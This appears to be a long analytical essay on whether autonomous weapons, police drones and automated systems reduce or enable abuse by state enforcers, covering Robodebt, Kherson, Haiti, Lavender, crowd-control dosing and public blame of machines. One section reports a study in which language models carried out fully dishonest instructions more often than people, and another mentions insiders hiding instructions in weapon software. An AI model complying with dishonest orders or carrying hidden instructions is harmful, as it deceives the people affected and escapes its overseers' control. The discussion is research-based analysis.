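The roboticist Ronald Arkin (2010), in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that robots could one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Engineers can build a robot without anger or fear, and since it need not protect itself, it can hold its fire until the target is certain. Arkin contrasts this with a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted unnecessarily damaging property, or hitting or kicking a civilian. Those with high levels of anger were nearly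 twice as likely to have mistreated civilians as those with low levels. Fewer than half said they would report a member of their unit for unethical behaviour.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was much more worried about autonomous weapons, but he accepted much of this. In his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he wrote that such weapons would typically not act out of revenge, panic, anger or spite, and that "robots also do not rape". He added that they would not torture civilians unless somebody programmed them to.

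Arkin also lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, and calls these ways of thinking "alien" to artificial intelligence. Some are private motives that a machine lacks, such as revenge, looting and lust for power. But a commander may also order civilians killed to help win the war or to punish a population into obedience, and he can use machines for either purpose just as he can use soldiers. The argument that machines lack these motives therefore applies to abuse that rulers forbid or tolerate, but not to abuse that they order.

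Arkin supports a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they meet international standards. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he expects robots to outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and in wars between states rather than against insurgents. But much predation happens in civil wars, and much of the rest happens in ordinary policing, where the law limits force more strictly. Heyns thought autonomous weapons would have even more difficulty meeting those stricter limits.

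### Loyalty without loot

Heather Roff argues in a 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that an authoritarian ruler has to keep the people who carry out his violence satisfied with money, status or goods. Autonomous weapons need none of these, and he could also use them to intimidate the supporters he now has to reward. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a similar argument. Even dictators depend on supporters who can abandon or overthrow them, and an army and police force of obedient drones and robots would end that dependence. A ruler with such forces would not need to let troops live off civilians.

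Roff accepts that institutions consist of people, who want something in return for their support. A ruler with machines would still need people to program, repair and command them, and each would control far more force than a man with a rifle. With a bribe of 20 and a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the honesty wage includes a premium of 180 per soldier, so keeping 10,000 soldiers honest costs 1.8 million per pay period. If 200 operators and technicians replaced them, and each could sell favours worth 1,000 with the same chance of getting caught, the premium would rise to 9,000 per person and the total would again be 1.8 million.

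The ruler saves money only if he can watch 200 people better than he could watch 10,000. He probably can, because software can record what operators do. If the records raise the chance of detection to one in two, the premium falls to 1,000 per operator and the total to 200,000. But someone who isn't taking a share has to read the records.

A ruler with an army of obedient machines could still face a coup. Heyns repeats the observation that robots do not stage coups, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that insiders could hide instructions in the software or that attackers could seize control of it. Unlike an officer plotting a coup, who has to persuade other officers to join him, an engineer with hidden access to the system may be able to act alone. A ruler who fears this may indulge a few engineers as carefully as he once indulged his generals.

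### Extortion after the soldier has gone

With an automated gate, nobody at the roadside collects 500 francs for opening it. But soldiers make money at roadblocks because drivers pay to avoid delay, and a machine can delay a truck as well as a soldier can. If a camera flags the truck and only a clerk in the capital can clear it, the clerk can demand payment for doing so.

The driver might still pay less than before. In the earlier example of a road with four independent posts, he paid 80 in total, whereas a single owner would have charged 50. A clerk who controls every gate on the road is in the same position as the single owner. He also has no gun, and in Aceh a gun raised the price by about 17 per cent. But the driver cannot haggle with him or take another route if the same system covers every road.

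A government can use software to demand money it has no right to, even if no clerk takes a bribe and no official pockets any of the money.

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Claimants' entitlements depended on their income in each fortnight. The tax office usually had only their annual income, so the software spread that sum evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what they had reported.

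Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in six months, then loses his job and claims benefits for the next six months, truthfully reporting no income. The software divides A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year and counts A$1,000 as income in each, including those for which he reported nothing. He then owes a debt unless he can find payslips, perhaps several years old, that prove otherwise. The method worked tolerably for people with steady wages but badly for people with irregular work, who are more likely to need benefits.

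When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the invalid debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income was inconsistent with the law.

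Robodebt is a borderline case of predation, because the threat behind it was a debt collector and not a gun. But like a toll at a roadblock, it was a demand without legal basis, and many people paid because contesting it was harder. It also reached far more people than a squad of soldiers could stop on a road. Its uniform rule, however, made it easier to end than roadblock extortion in South Sudan, where convicting the soldiers at one checkpoint does not stop those at the next. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case and stopped relying on income averaging alone, and it later had to refund the money.

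Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI systems which learn and act by themselves will escape the law, because courts will be unable to classify their actions as legal or illegal. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so it doesn't test this claim. But it does suggest that if a more advanced system calculated each person's debt in a different way, victims might find no common flaw to challenge in court.

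### Looting moves to the budget

Drones don't steal household goods for themselves, so looting should end wherever no soldiers follow them. But Heyns expected autonomous weapons to work alongside people at first. Soldiers who enter a town after drones have driven out the residents can still loot the unguarded houses.

Officers can also steal from the machines' budget. A drone fleet needs batteries, engines and software licences, and a corrupt officer can bill the treasury for aircraft that never fly, much as Mobutu's army kept dead soldiers on its payroll. This may cost the ruler as much as looting did. But the loss is spread across taxpayers, and no one sees a soldier take their belongings, so it probably gives fewer people a personal reason to join the rebels.

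### Carpenter's reply on sexual violence

At UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, several supporters argued that machines would never commit rape. The political scientist Charli Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that they were treating rape as something undisciplined soldiers do on impulse, although governments have also ordered it. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, defines rape by what the perpetrator does to the victim's body, including with an object, and does not mention desire. A dictator could therefore have a machine programmed to commit rape. Homayounnejad and Overill also think humanoid robots with enough manual dexterity could do this.

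Carpenter cites Cohen's data on 86 civil wars as evidence that states are deeply involved in wartime rape. State forces were reported to have committed rape in 67 of those wars, and in 85 per cent of the 67 there were reports of rape in detention. The figures do not show whether commanders ordered the rapes, and commanders often tolerate rape without ordering it. A ruler who wants rape as policy has little need of an expensive robot, since he can find men to do it.

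*Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes the claim that robots don't rape as part of an effort to win acceptance for robot soldiers. Even if the claim serves that purpose, machines that took over patrols and checkpoints would probably prevent a good deal of rape. They would prevent the least in prisons, as long as people still guard and interrogate the prisoners.

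Carpenter's objection to the comparison supporters make is harder to answer. They compare the machine with an average soldier whose government does not want war crimes, and leave out governments that do and soldiers who refuse to obey. She quotes Human Rights Watch's warning that a leader with fully autonomous weapons would not have to fear that his forces might resist an order to attack civilians.

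Her point and Arkin's can go into one comparison. Let u be the number of abuses that soldiers commit without orders, N the number that the ruler orders, and r the share of those orders that soldiers refuse. Soldiers then commit u + (1 − r)N abuses. Machines that do exactly what the ruler wants commit N, so they reduce the total only if

u > r × N

In an invented example, soldiers commit 50 abuses a year without orders and refuse three in ten orders to commit abuses, while machines commit only the abuses they are ordered to and refuse none. If the ruler orders 100 abuses a year, soldiers commit 120 and machines 100. If he orders 200, soldiers commit 190 and machines 200. Machines commit fewer abuses than soldiers as long as he orders fewer than about 167. Replacing soldiers with machines therefore helps most when the ruler orders no abuse, and makes things worse when he orders a great deal,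 because no one is left to refuse. The example also assumes that machines never select the wrong target, which understates the harm they would do.

### Operators who can see their victims

A remote-controlled drone still has a human enforcer, who works from a distance. The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported in *They are hunting us* (2025) that Russian drone operators had been attacking civilians in Ukraine's Kherson region from across the Dnipro River since July 2024. They dropped explosives on people who were cycling, walking a dog or waiting for a bus. Sometimes they waited to strike until a car had stopped and its passengers had opened the doors. They also hit ambulances. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

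The commission interviewed 91 people from the area, examined more than 300 videos, and concluded that the operators could see clearly that their targets were civilians. Arkin argues that a robot can hold its fire because it does not need to protect itself. An operator across the river can do the same, since a woman with a dog poses no danger to him. These operators attacked anyway, so distance prevented them from robbing anybody but did not make them restrained.

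Some of the operators may have been pursuing private aims, such as enjoyment and public admiration, which an operator can get without going near his victim. Telegram channels that appeared to belong to the units, or to people close to them, posted the footage in the style of a video game, often with music, and called the operators "hunters". One channel had more than 50,000 followers. A doctor in Kherson compared the attacks to a safari.

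The commission nevertheless found that the attacks were state policy, intended to spread terror. They went on for more than ten months and required a steady supply of equipment and crews, and the authorities took no known step to stop them. The channels also repeatedly announced a "red zone" in which any vehicle was a target, and told residents to leave. This points to a plan, whereas inaction alone could also mean that the authorities tolerated abuse. Russia did not answer the commission's questions, and the commission could not corroborate Russian allegations of similar attacks by Ukraine. Kherson is therefore mainly a case of ordered violence, though some operators may also have enjoyed it.

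Recording abuses does not restrain anyone if the people in charge approve of them. Heyns had hoped that a digital trail would make robots easier to hold to account than soldiers, and in Kherson the drones' footage did help investigators, who worked out where 124 of the videos had been filmed. But people linked to the attackers had published the footage themselves to frighten residents. By October 2025 the attacks extended along more than 300 kilometres of the river, according to the United Nations (2025), and the Saudi Gazette (2025) put the number of civilians killed at more than 200.

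### Private searches and false names

An officer with a grudge no longer has to follow his victim if he can look up her location in a database. A 2016 Associated Press investigation, *Across US, police officers abuse confidential databases*, found more than 325 cases between 2013 and 2015 in which misuse of such databases led to a firing, a suspension or a resignation. Officers had looked up romantic partners, neighbours, business associates and journalists. The police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, used licence-plate cameras to check on his former girlfriend's car 164 times and her new boyfriend's 64 times.

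*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that Flock Safety has such cameras in more than 6,000 American cities. Police must enter a reason for each search, but they often write something so vague that an auditor cannot tell whether the search was proper. The company cannot detect abuse by its users. The cameras make stalking easier, but their logs also make it easier to prove if someone checks them. The exact count from Sedgwick exists only because the system kept a log. A policeman who sat outside a woman's house 164 times in the 1980s would have left no such record.

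A malicious informer can also exploit a machine enforcer by getting an innocent person's name onto its list of targets, and human review might do little to stop him. The Israeli military, which has used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza, says that analysts verify each target. According to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, analysts spent only 20 seconds on each, checking whether the person was male.

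At 20 seconds a name, one analyst can approve 1,440 names in an eight-hour shift. If one name in a hundred came from an informer with a grudge, he would approve about 14 innocent people a day, and checking their sex would not reveal the lie. An officer who spent two hours on each name would get through only four, but he might discover the informer's motive, such as an unpaid debt. There is no evidence that personal enemies put names into Lavender, but a check of this kind could not keep such names out. A false name also does more harm when it leads to a missile strike than when it leads to an arrest, because soldiers who arrest the wrong man can release him.

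### Cheating through a machine

People who instruct machines may also behave worse than they would if they had to act themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025). In the basic task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying.

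When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. About 75 per cent were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, and between 12 and 16 per cent when they only chose a goal for the machine, somewhere between accuracy and profit. Setting a goal let people profit from lies without asking for them. Superiors can do much the same by phrasing an order vaguely so that they can later deny having given it.

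In other studies, participants gave written instructions either to a person or to a language model. People carried out fully dishonest instructions in roughly 25 to 40 per cent of cases, although they would have earned more by complying. The models carried them out in roughly 60 to 95 per cent. Adding prohibitions to the models' instructions reduced their compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their rates are a poor guide to current models, but the finding about people is probably less dated.

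Lying about dice is very different from policing. In the experiments, the sums were small, there was no victim to see or hear, and no participant had a superior to please or a court to fear. A police chief who tells a system to maximise recovered debts or arrests has more to lose if the result is unlawful, which may make him more careful. But he may also be under pressure to produce good figures, as Colombia's colonels were. The experiments support the conclusion that a vague goal and an obedient agent make it easier to ask for something wrong, but they do not show how many officials would use a machine to hurt people.

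### Gains that survive the objections

Replacing soldiers with machines ends some abuses whatever the ruler intends, because those abuses require an enforcer to be physically present. A soldier who is no longer at the roadside cannot take a driver's money, beat him or rape a passenger. Looting by enforcers in person also ends where no troops follow the machines. The operators in Kherson, who killed people they could see were civilians, could not steal from them. The abuses that require presence include much of what travellers and villagers suffer from badly paid troops.

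Machine enforcers also help a ruler who wants restraint, because he has fewer people to pay and watch, and records that can show what each of them did. It is less certain that machines would reduce vendettas, because fewer people could use them for a private quarrel but each of those people could reach many more victims. When the ruler orders the abuse, machines do not protect civilians from it, and they replace soldiers who might have refused.

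How much abuse the machines remove depends on which soldiers they replace. Suppose that 500 of a ruler's 1,000 soldiers man checkpoints and commit nearly all the robbery, while the other 500 fight rebels in the hills. If machines take over the checkpoints and the ruler does not send the displaced soldiers to other roads, robbery almost ends. If machines take over the fighting, robbery continues as before, and it may double if he sends the soldiers from the hills to open new checkpoints. A ruler short of money has good reason to automate the fighting first, because it is more dangerous for his soldiers and because those at the checkpoints support themselves by robbery.

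## Setting the level of force in remote and automated crowd-control weapons

A ruler who automates crowd control has to decide in advance much of what a policeman decides on the spot. He has to choose how much gas, speed or explosive a machine will use and, if software picks the targets, the confidence threshold for marking somebody. A mistake in either setting can cause excess violence even if nobody has a private aim. Less-lethal weapons, such as tear gas, rubber bullets and electric shocks, leave some room for such mistakes because police use them to hurt or disperse people without killing them, but they can still kill.

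### Who decides in Tirana, Florida and Port-au-Prince

On 28 November 2026 thousands of people gathered in central Tirana, Albania, to demand the resignation of Prime Minister Edi Rama. Some threw stones and Molotov cocktails, and the police used water cannon and tear gas. Oslobođenje's *Sukobi u Tirani na Dan nezavisnosti* (2026) reports that police dropped tear gas from drones over Skanderbeg Square and that social media footage also showed this. Militarnyi's *Albanian Police Use Drones to Disperse Anti-Government Protests* (2026) cites a journalist who said the drones dropped six canisters, returned to ministry roofs and picked up six more. Hospitals treated 61 people after the day's clashes, but that figure doesn't separate out those injured by the drones.

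Police officers presumably decided each drop, since no report suggests that software chose where the gas fell. The rules they followed are less clear. Gazeta Shqip reported in *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve* that the crowd received no warning, and asked what protocol lets police drop gas on peaceful protesters, journalists and passers-by.

At least nine schools in Georgia, Florida and Colorado were due to have drones this school year for use against a gunman, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Press reports call the Austin company behind them either Mithril Defense or Campus Guardian Angel. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) explains that a teacher presses an alarm button and pilots in Austin then fly the drones, aiming to confront the gunman within 15 seconds. The pilot first orders him to drop his weapon and, if he refuses,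 uses sirens, pepper balls and flash-bangs, according to The Washington Times (2025). The drones can also ram him. A pilot in another state, rather than the teacher who called for help, therefore decides how much force to use. As of May 2026, nobody had used the drones in a real shooting.

Haiti's government uses explosive drones against the gangs that control much of Port-au-Prince. A pilot wearing goggles watches the drone's video feed and steers it until it explodes, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026). The drones belong to a task force of Haitian police and foreign contractors from Vectus Global, run by the former US Navy SEAL Erik Prince. The task force is outside normal police oversight, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. In *Haiti*, Amnesty International asks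 the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework.

*Civilians killed by Haiti gov't drone strikes* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 deaths in 141 drone operations in Haiti between March 2025 and 21 January 2026. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who apparently did not belong to a gang. Paton Walsh and Hu (2026), in *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs*, put the number of strikes at more than 2,000 by October 2026. Prince told them that wars are won by "taking significant numbers of enemy manpower off the battlefield". Most of the deaths are therefore probably close to what the people in charge wanted, though the deaths of bystanders may not be. Salvadoran troops who arrived in late October also brought explosive drones, and three of the soldiers died in an accident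 while handling one.

### American attempts at a ban

In 2016, Dallas police became the first to kill a suspect with a robot when they used one to detonate explosives during a standoff with a sniper. *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022) recalled the case when San Francisco allowed its own police to use robots this way. The city soon reversed the decision. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, this made San Francisco the first city to ban deadly force by police robots.

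In October 2026 Liliana Bakhtiari, a member of Atlanta's city council, proposed to bar the city's police from acquiring AI tools that can use lethal force without human oversight (Abusaid, *‘Robots with guns’*, 2026). The measure is called the H.A.L.T. Act, for Human Authority over Lethal Technology (WSB-TV, *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate*, 2026). As described, the act would not have stopped the police in Tirana from dropping tear gas, because tear gas is a less-lethal weapon and a person presumably decided each drop.

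EFF wants bans to cover all bodily harm by drones and robots, including harm from pepper spray, rubber bullets and Tasers. It argues that whether American police arm their drones now depends more on manufacturers' ethics than on law. It cites a podcast in which the head of Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, called it misguided for his company to ban uses that seem bad to people in Silicon Valley. But he was answering a question about the military, so his answer is weaker evidence of what he would sell to the police. A backlash previously led another manufacturer, Axon, to pause its plans for Taser-armed drones in schools.

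Guariglia wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (30 November 2026) that Americans were realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. San Francisco's policy is at least a partial exception. State bills have differed on whether to bind the police. According to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*, a Massachusetts bill made an exception for police bomb squads, while a Montana bill would have applied to local police as well as civilians.

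### Why the right dose is hard to find

The operator of a gas drone can count the canisters but cannot measure how much gas people breathe in. The harm depends roughly on the concentration of the gas multiplied by the time a person spends in it. Wind changes the concentration, and the density of the crowd affects how long people stay in the gas.

In an invented example, a load of gas canisters covers 2,000 people, and 200 of them can get out of the cloud each minute. A healthy adult can stand 20 minutes of the gas without serious injury, but somebody with asthma can stand only four. The last person gets out after ten minutes, so the healthy adults escape serious injury. But after four minutes 1,200 people are still in the cloud, and if one in 20 has asthma, the gas seriously injures 60 of them. If the wind drops and the concentration doubles, the limit for people with asthma falls to two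 minutes and the gas seriously injures 80.

Using half as many canisters in the original wind would raise the asthmatics' limit to eight minutes and reduce the number injured to 20. But a fit young man in swimming goggles might then stay and keep throwing stones. The people police most want to move can often stand the most gas, so a dose that moves them may be dangerous for elderly bystanders.

The UN human rights office's 2020 guidance on less-lethal weapons limits force mainly by restricting how police use the weapons. It warns against using irritants in confined spaces, where people may suffocate or crush one another. A packed square with few exits can be almost as dangerous. The guidance also warns police not to fire irritant projectiles at people's heads or faces. It is hard to ensure that canisters dropped from a drone miss people's heads, because heads and shoulders make up most of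 what lies beneath it in a dense crowd. Ignoring air resistance, a canister that falls 30 metres lands at nearly 90 kilometres an hour.

Medical research suggests that the projectiles that carry chemical irritants can injure people more severely than the irritants themselves. In 2017 the physician Rohini Haar and colleagues published reviews of earlier studies of injuries from crowd-control weapons. Among 5,131 people injured by chemical irritants, two died and 58 were left with permanent disabilities. About 9 per cent of all the injuries were severe, compared with 27 per cent of those caused by the canisters and other projectiles that carried the irritant.

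Rubber bullets and similar projectiles did far more damage. Of 1,984 people they injured, 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. About half the deaths followed a blow to the head or neck. These figures cover injured people who appeared in medical studies, so they greatly overstate the danger to an average protester. They are more useful for comparing weapons, though studies of different weapons may have selected different kinds of patients.

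A drone that rams people raises the same problem. The school drones weigh 4 to 6 pounds and can fly at up to 70 miles per hour, according to The Washington Times. At that speed a 5-pound drone has about 1,100 joules of energy, roughly ten times as much as a baseball pitched at 90 miles per hour. At half the speed it has a quarter as much. The pilot can choose the speed, but has only seconds to do so, in a corridor where children may be running. EFF points out that the company's demonstrations use stationary mannequins, and that it is unclear whether the drones can see who is behind the target.

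Crowding matters even more with explosives. Il Post calculates that each drone in Haiti killed about eight people on average, while the similar drones that armies use in Ukraine usually kill one. Il Post divided the deaths by the number of operations, so the figure for Haiti is too high if some operations used several drones. But its explanation is sensible, since drones in Ukraine often hit people in deserted areas, while those in Haiti explode in crowded neighbourhoods. The deadliest strike in Haiti killed 57 people, according to IntelliNews.

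### Finding 50 violent people among 20,000

No operator can watch every person in a large crowd, so police may want software to pick out those who are violent. A false positive here is a peaceful person whom the software wrongly marks as violent, and the term is unrelated to the Colombian soldiers' murders known as "false positives". Suppose that 20,000 people attend a protest, 50 of them are violent, and the system can run at either of two settings.

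| Setting | Violent people marked | Violent people missed | Peaceful people marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: finds 95% of the violent, wrongly marks 2% of the peaceful | 48 | 2 | 399 |
| Strict: finds 70% of the violent, wrongly marks 0.2% of the peaceful | 35 | 15 | 40 |

At the loose setting, almost nine out of ten people the system marks are peaceful, even though it judges 98 per cent of peaceful people correctly. This happens because peaceful people outnumber violent ones by about 400 to one. Even at the strict setting, slightly more than half of those it marks are peaceful.

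The strict setting spares 359 more peaceful people than the loose one but misses 13 more violent ones. The loose setting is therefore better only if leaving one violent person alone does more harm than using force on about 28 peaceful people. That might be true if the violent people were carrying guns, but it is unlikely if they were throwing eggs.

The right setting also depends on how many people are violent, which the police do not know beforehand. If only five of the 20,000 were violent, the strict setting would mark three or four of them and 40 peaceful people. If 2,000 were violent, it would mark 1,400 of them and only 36 peaceful people. Police who tested the system during a riot would therefore overestimate how well it would perform at an ordinary march.

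Repeated checks would mark more peaceful people. If the strict system checked everyone once a minute and its mistakes were independent, it would mark about 2,260 peaceful people in an hour. In practice, some mistakes would recur with the same people, such as a man whose umbrella looks like a club, so the total would be lower, but probably still well above 40.

A human operator could check each mark before the machine used force. At 20 seconds each, the time that analysts reportedly spent on names from Israel's Lavender system, one operator would need two and a half hours to check the 447 marks at the loose setting. By then most of the crowd would have moved. The police could hire more operators, or the operator could approve marks without really looking. Either approach might satisfy a law that requires "human oversight", but only hiring more operators would protect anybody.

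### One fault in every city

Police officers make mistakes too, but usually independently of one another. Suppose officers guard protests in 100 cities on the same day, with a 2 per cent chance in each city that they badly misjudge the force they need. On average, this would happen in two cities. The chance of it happening in ten or more is less than one in 20,000.

Now suppose that identical machines guard all 100 protests, and that there is a 2 per cent chance that their latest software has a serious fault that makes them use too much force. The average number of cities where this happens is again two, but the actual number is either zero or 100. A ruler who looked only at the average would think the machines no more dangerous than the officers.

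The difference matters because many people wait for others before they protest. If machines injure peaceful people in 100 cities on one afternoon, people in each city have local victims and can see those in other cities on the news. Scattered mistakes also let the ruler compare cities. If officers in one city injure ten times as many people as officers elsewhere, he can ask what they did differently, but a fault that affects every city equally may look like a normal result of crowd control.

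Human faults can also be widespread, because officers share training and orders. Colombia's rewards for kills led soldiers in many places into the same crime. Some software faults affect only a few cities at a time because they appear only in certain conditions, such as low sun or heavy rain. A ruler could also scatter the faults by running different software in different regions, but he would then have several systems to test and correct.

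Today's remote-controlled drones fall between the two cases. Each pilot makes his own mistakes, but pilots may share equipment, instructions and a control room. A 12-person team in Austin monitors the school drones, according to The Washington Times, so a failure there could affect schools in three states at once. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a shared fault spread widely even though the software was simple.

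### What calm streets conceal

A ruler cannot tell from a quiet week alone whether his machines are well set. The streets may be quiet because people are content, because the machines have frightened them, or because it rained. The dose and the detection setting can each be too low, right or too high, and several of the nine combinations can produce the same quiet week.

A long period of calm can even be a sign that the machines are set too harshly. Suppose the ruler thinks it equally likely that the setting is correct and that it is too harsh. Under the correct setting, 90 weeks in 100 are calm, compared with 95 under the harsh one, because some people with grievances are afraid to protest. After 20 calm weeks in a row, the odds are about three to one that the setting is too harsh. The ruler is more likely to take those weeks as proof that it is correct.

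Unrest is no easier to interpret. A riot may break out because the police used too little force or because they used too much, as Indonesian rights groups thought they had in Jakarta in August 2026. The ruler is also more likely to hear about violent people the system misses than about peaceful people it targets. Officials will notice if a violent man it missed breaks a ministry window, but a peaceful woman it targeted may go home with burning eyes and tell only her family. If officials respond only to the errors they see, they will tend to make the settings harsher.

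In Haiti, looking only at the capital can give a misleading picture. The United Nations said in September 2026 that security operations had helped stop the gangs from expanding in Port-au-Prince and had cleared some areas, including parts of the centre. Yet Paton Walsh and Hu report that the gangs are moving faster into other parts of the country, including farming areas, and that forced recruitment of children has tripled in a year. UNICEF estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of gang members are minors, and a police commander said that gangs under attack leave their youngest behind to fight. A pilot who hits a gang position may therefore kill a boy whom the gang took by force, and a count of cleared streets would not include his death.

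Independent counts can reveal harm that is not apparent when the streets are calm. The UN mission in Haiti, BINUH, found at least 95 people without gang ties among the victims of security operations between April and June 2026. Explosive drones had killed or injured nine of them, including six children. *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that these operations killed or injured more than 800 people. By these figures, drones accounted for less than a tenth of the known civilian victims, so making them safer would not have prevented most of the harm to civilians. The figures do not show that drones are more accurate than police with rifles, because that comparison would also require the number of gang members each had hit.

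In Tirana, protesters marched on the government building again the day after the police dropped the gas. Militarnyi reported no new clashes at the start of the march. The police could see the calmer start as a success or the protesters' return as a failure. To learn whether the dose was right, they would need to know who went to hospital, who stayed at home and why.

### The case for logs and central resetting

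Machines have two advantages that could outweigh much of this. They can record the time, place and amount of every use of force, and an engineer can change the settings on all of them at once. A police chief who finds that his officers use too much gas has to retrain thousands of people, and the effect of the training may fade, as it seemed to among Ghana's traffic officers. If machines released the gas, he might be able to lower the dose everywhere by the next morning.

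Whether machines or human officers do less harm depends largely on how soon somebody notices and corrects the problem. Suppose a fault causes each of 1,000 machines to injure one innocent person a day. If engineers find and fix it in ten days, the machines injure 10,000 people. Now suppose 50 of 1,000 officers have a bad habit that leads each of them to injure one innocent person a day. If it takes 200 days to find and retrain them, they also injure 10,000 people. In this example, the machines do less harm only if engineers fix the fault in less than ten days.

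Logs help engineers find some faults quickly. If a drone drops 12 canisters when the operator ordered six, the log is enough to show the error. A false positive is harder to find, because the log records a peaceful man in the same way as a violent one. At the loose setting in the earlier example, the log would list 447 marked people without showing which 399 were innocent. But if investigators looked into 50 marks chosen at random, they would find that about 45 were mistakes. That is much less work than questioning witnesses across a city, so logs are an advantage as long as somebody uses them this way.

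A government may also keep the records to itself. Haiti's drones send live video to their operators, so somebody could have recorded every strike. But the government, the police and Vectus Global did not answer Human Rights Watch's requests for comment, according to Caribbean Net Roundup. The mother of a six-year-old girl killed in one strike had to tell researchers that innocent people live and raise children in the areas the gangs control.

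### Casualty limits in Gaza

Press reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza suggest that a military can change its settings quickly. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that within hours of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, Israel's military let mid-ranking officers order strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians each. The limit had usually been much lower in earlier wars. In November 2023, amid an international outcry, the military halved the limit for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat, but its rules remained looser than before the war.

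The Guardian reported in April 2024 that, according to one intelligence source, the number of civilian deaths the military would accept "went up and down" and at one point was as low as five. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that the number of people Lavender marked as suspected militants also changed, depending on the threshold officers set for counting someone as a militant. At its peak, the system had marked 37,000 people. Setting that threshold is the same choice as picking the loose or strict setting in the crowd, except that the people Lavender marked risked being bombed.

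Most of this evidence comes from anonymous officers. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said that it had followed the law. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and denied that it was a list of people to attack. The casualty limits were orders to human officers, so a ruler can change such limits without autonomous weapons.

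Still, the reports count against the idea that central control leads to restraint. The same military raised its limit within hours and lowered it within weeks. Autonomous weapons cannot refuse as soldiers can, so they would apply any new limit, higher or lower, to the next target.

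## Whom the public blames when a machine does the harm

When a policeman kills a protester, people can blame him by name. If a machine does it, they can blame the machine, the operator who was supposed to watch it, the commander who sent it or the government that bought it. The ruler can withdraw a machine, dismiss an operator or retire a commander, but if people blame the government, they may decide to get rid of the ruler.

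### Will people blame a machine?

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. He argued that it would be unjust to blame the programmer or the commander, because neither controlled the decision, and that nobody can punish a machine, because it cannot suffer. He also thought people typically "baulk" at holding a robot morally responsible. John Danaher added in 2016 that people would still want to see somebody punished, and he called this mismatch a "retribution gap".

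Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested a version of Sparrow's case on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system capable of making its own decisions. According to a 2023 draft of the article, participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, by 0.89 standard deviations, but its average score was still above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, so most people were evidently willing to hold a machine responsible.

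People can blame a machine more when it is called a robot. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, described accidents in various workplaces and called the equipment either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In two studies with about 145 people each, participants blamed the robot more than the machine, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. They thought robots were better able than machines to plan and control themselves. They blamed robots even though they thought them hardly able to feel anything, a view close to Sparrow's point that a machine cannot suffer.

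In a third study, 282 people read about an armed humanoid robot on a raid to capture or kill a terrorist. The robot fired its machine gun in unclear circumstances, and a girl later died of her wounds. Average blame on the robot was 2.95 out of seven when it was described as fairly simple, and 3.53 when it was described as having better sensors and needing less human oversight. Both scores are below the midpoint, unlike the score for Kneer and Christen's robot pilot. This may be because the pilot's crime was deliberate, while the humanoid's shooting may have been an accident.

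An average blame rating near the middle can also hide a split in opinion. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 people on harmful decisions by AI systems. Participants who thought it made no sense to blame a machine did not blame it, while the others blamed it as much as the people involved. A ruler who blames the software may therefore persuade part of the public and seem ridiculous to the rest.

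People who do blame machines seem to apply much the same standards to them as to humans. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 Americans a story in which an employee, a company or a robot, depending on the version, used a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Participants rated the action about equally wrong in all three versions, and whether the user knew of the danger mattered most. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found something similar in three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed both humans and machines more for breaking a norm than for following it, and the difference was about the same for each.

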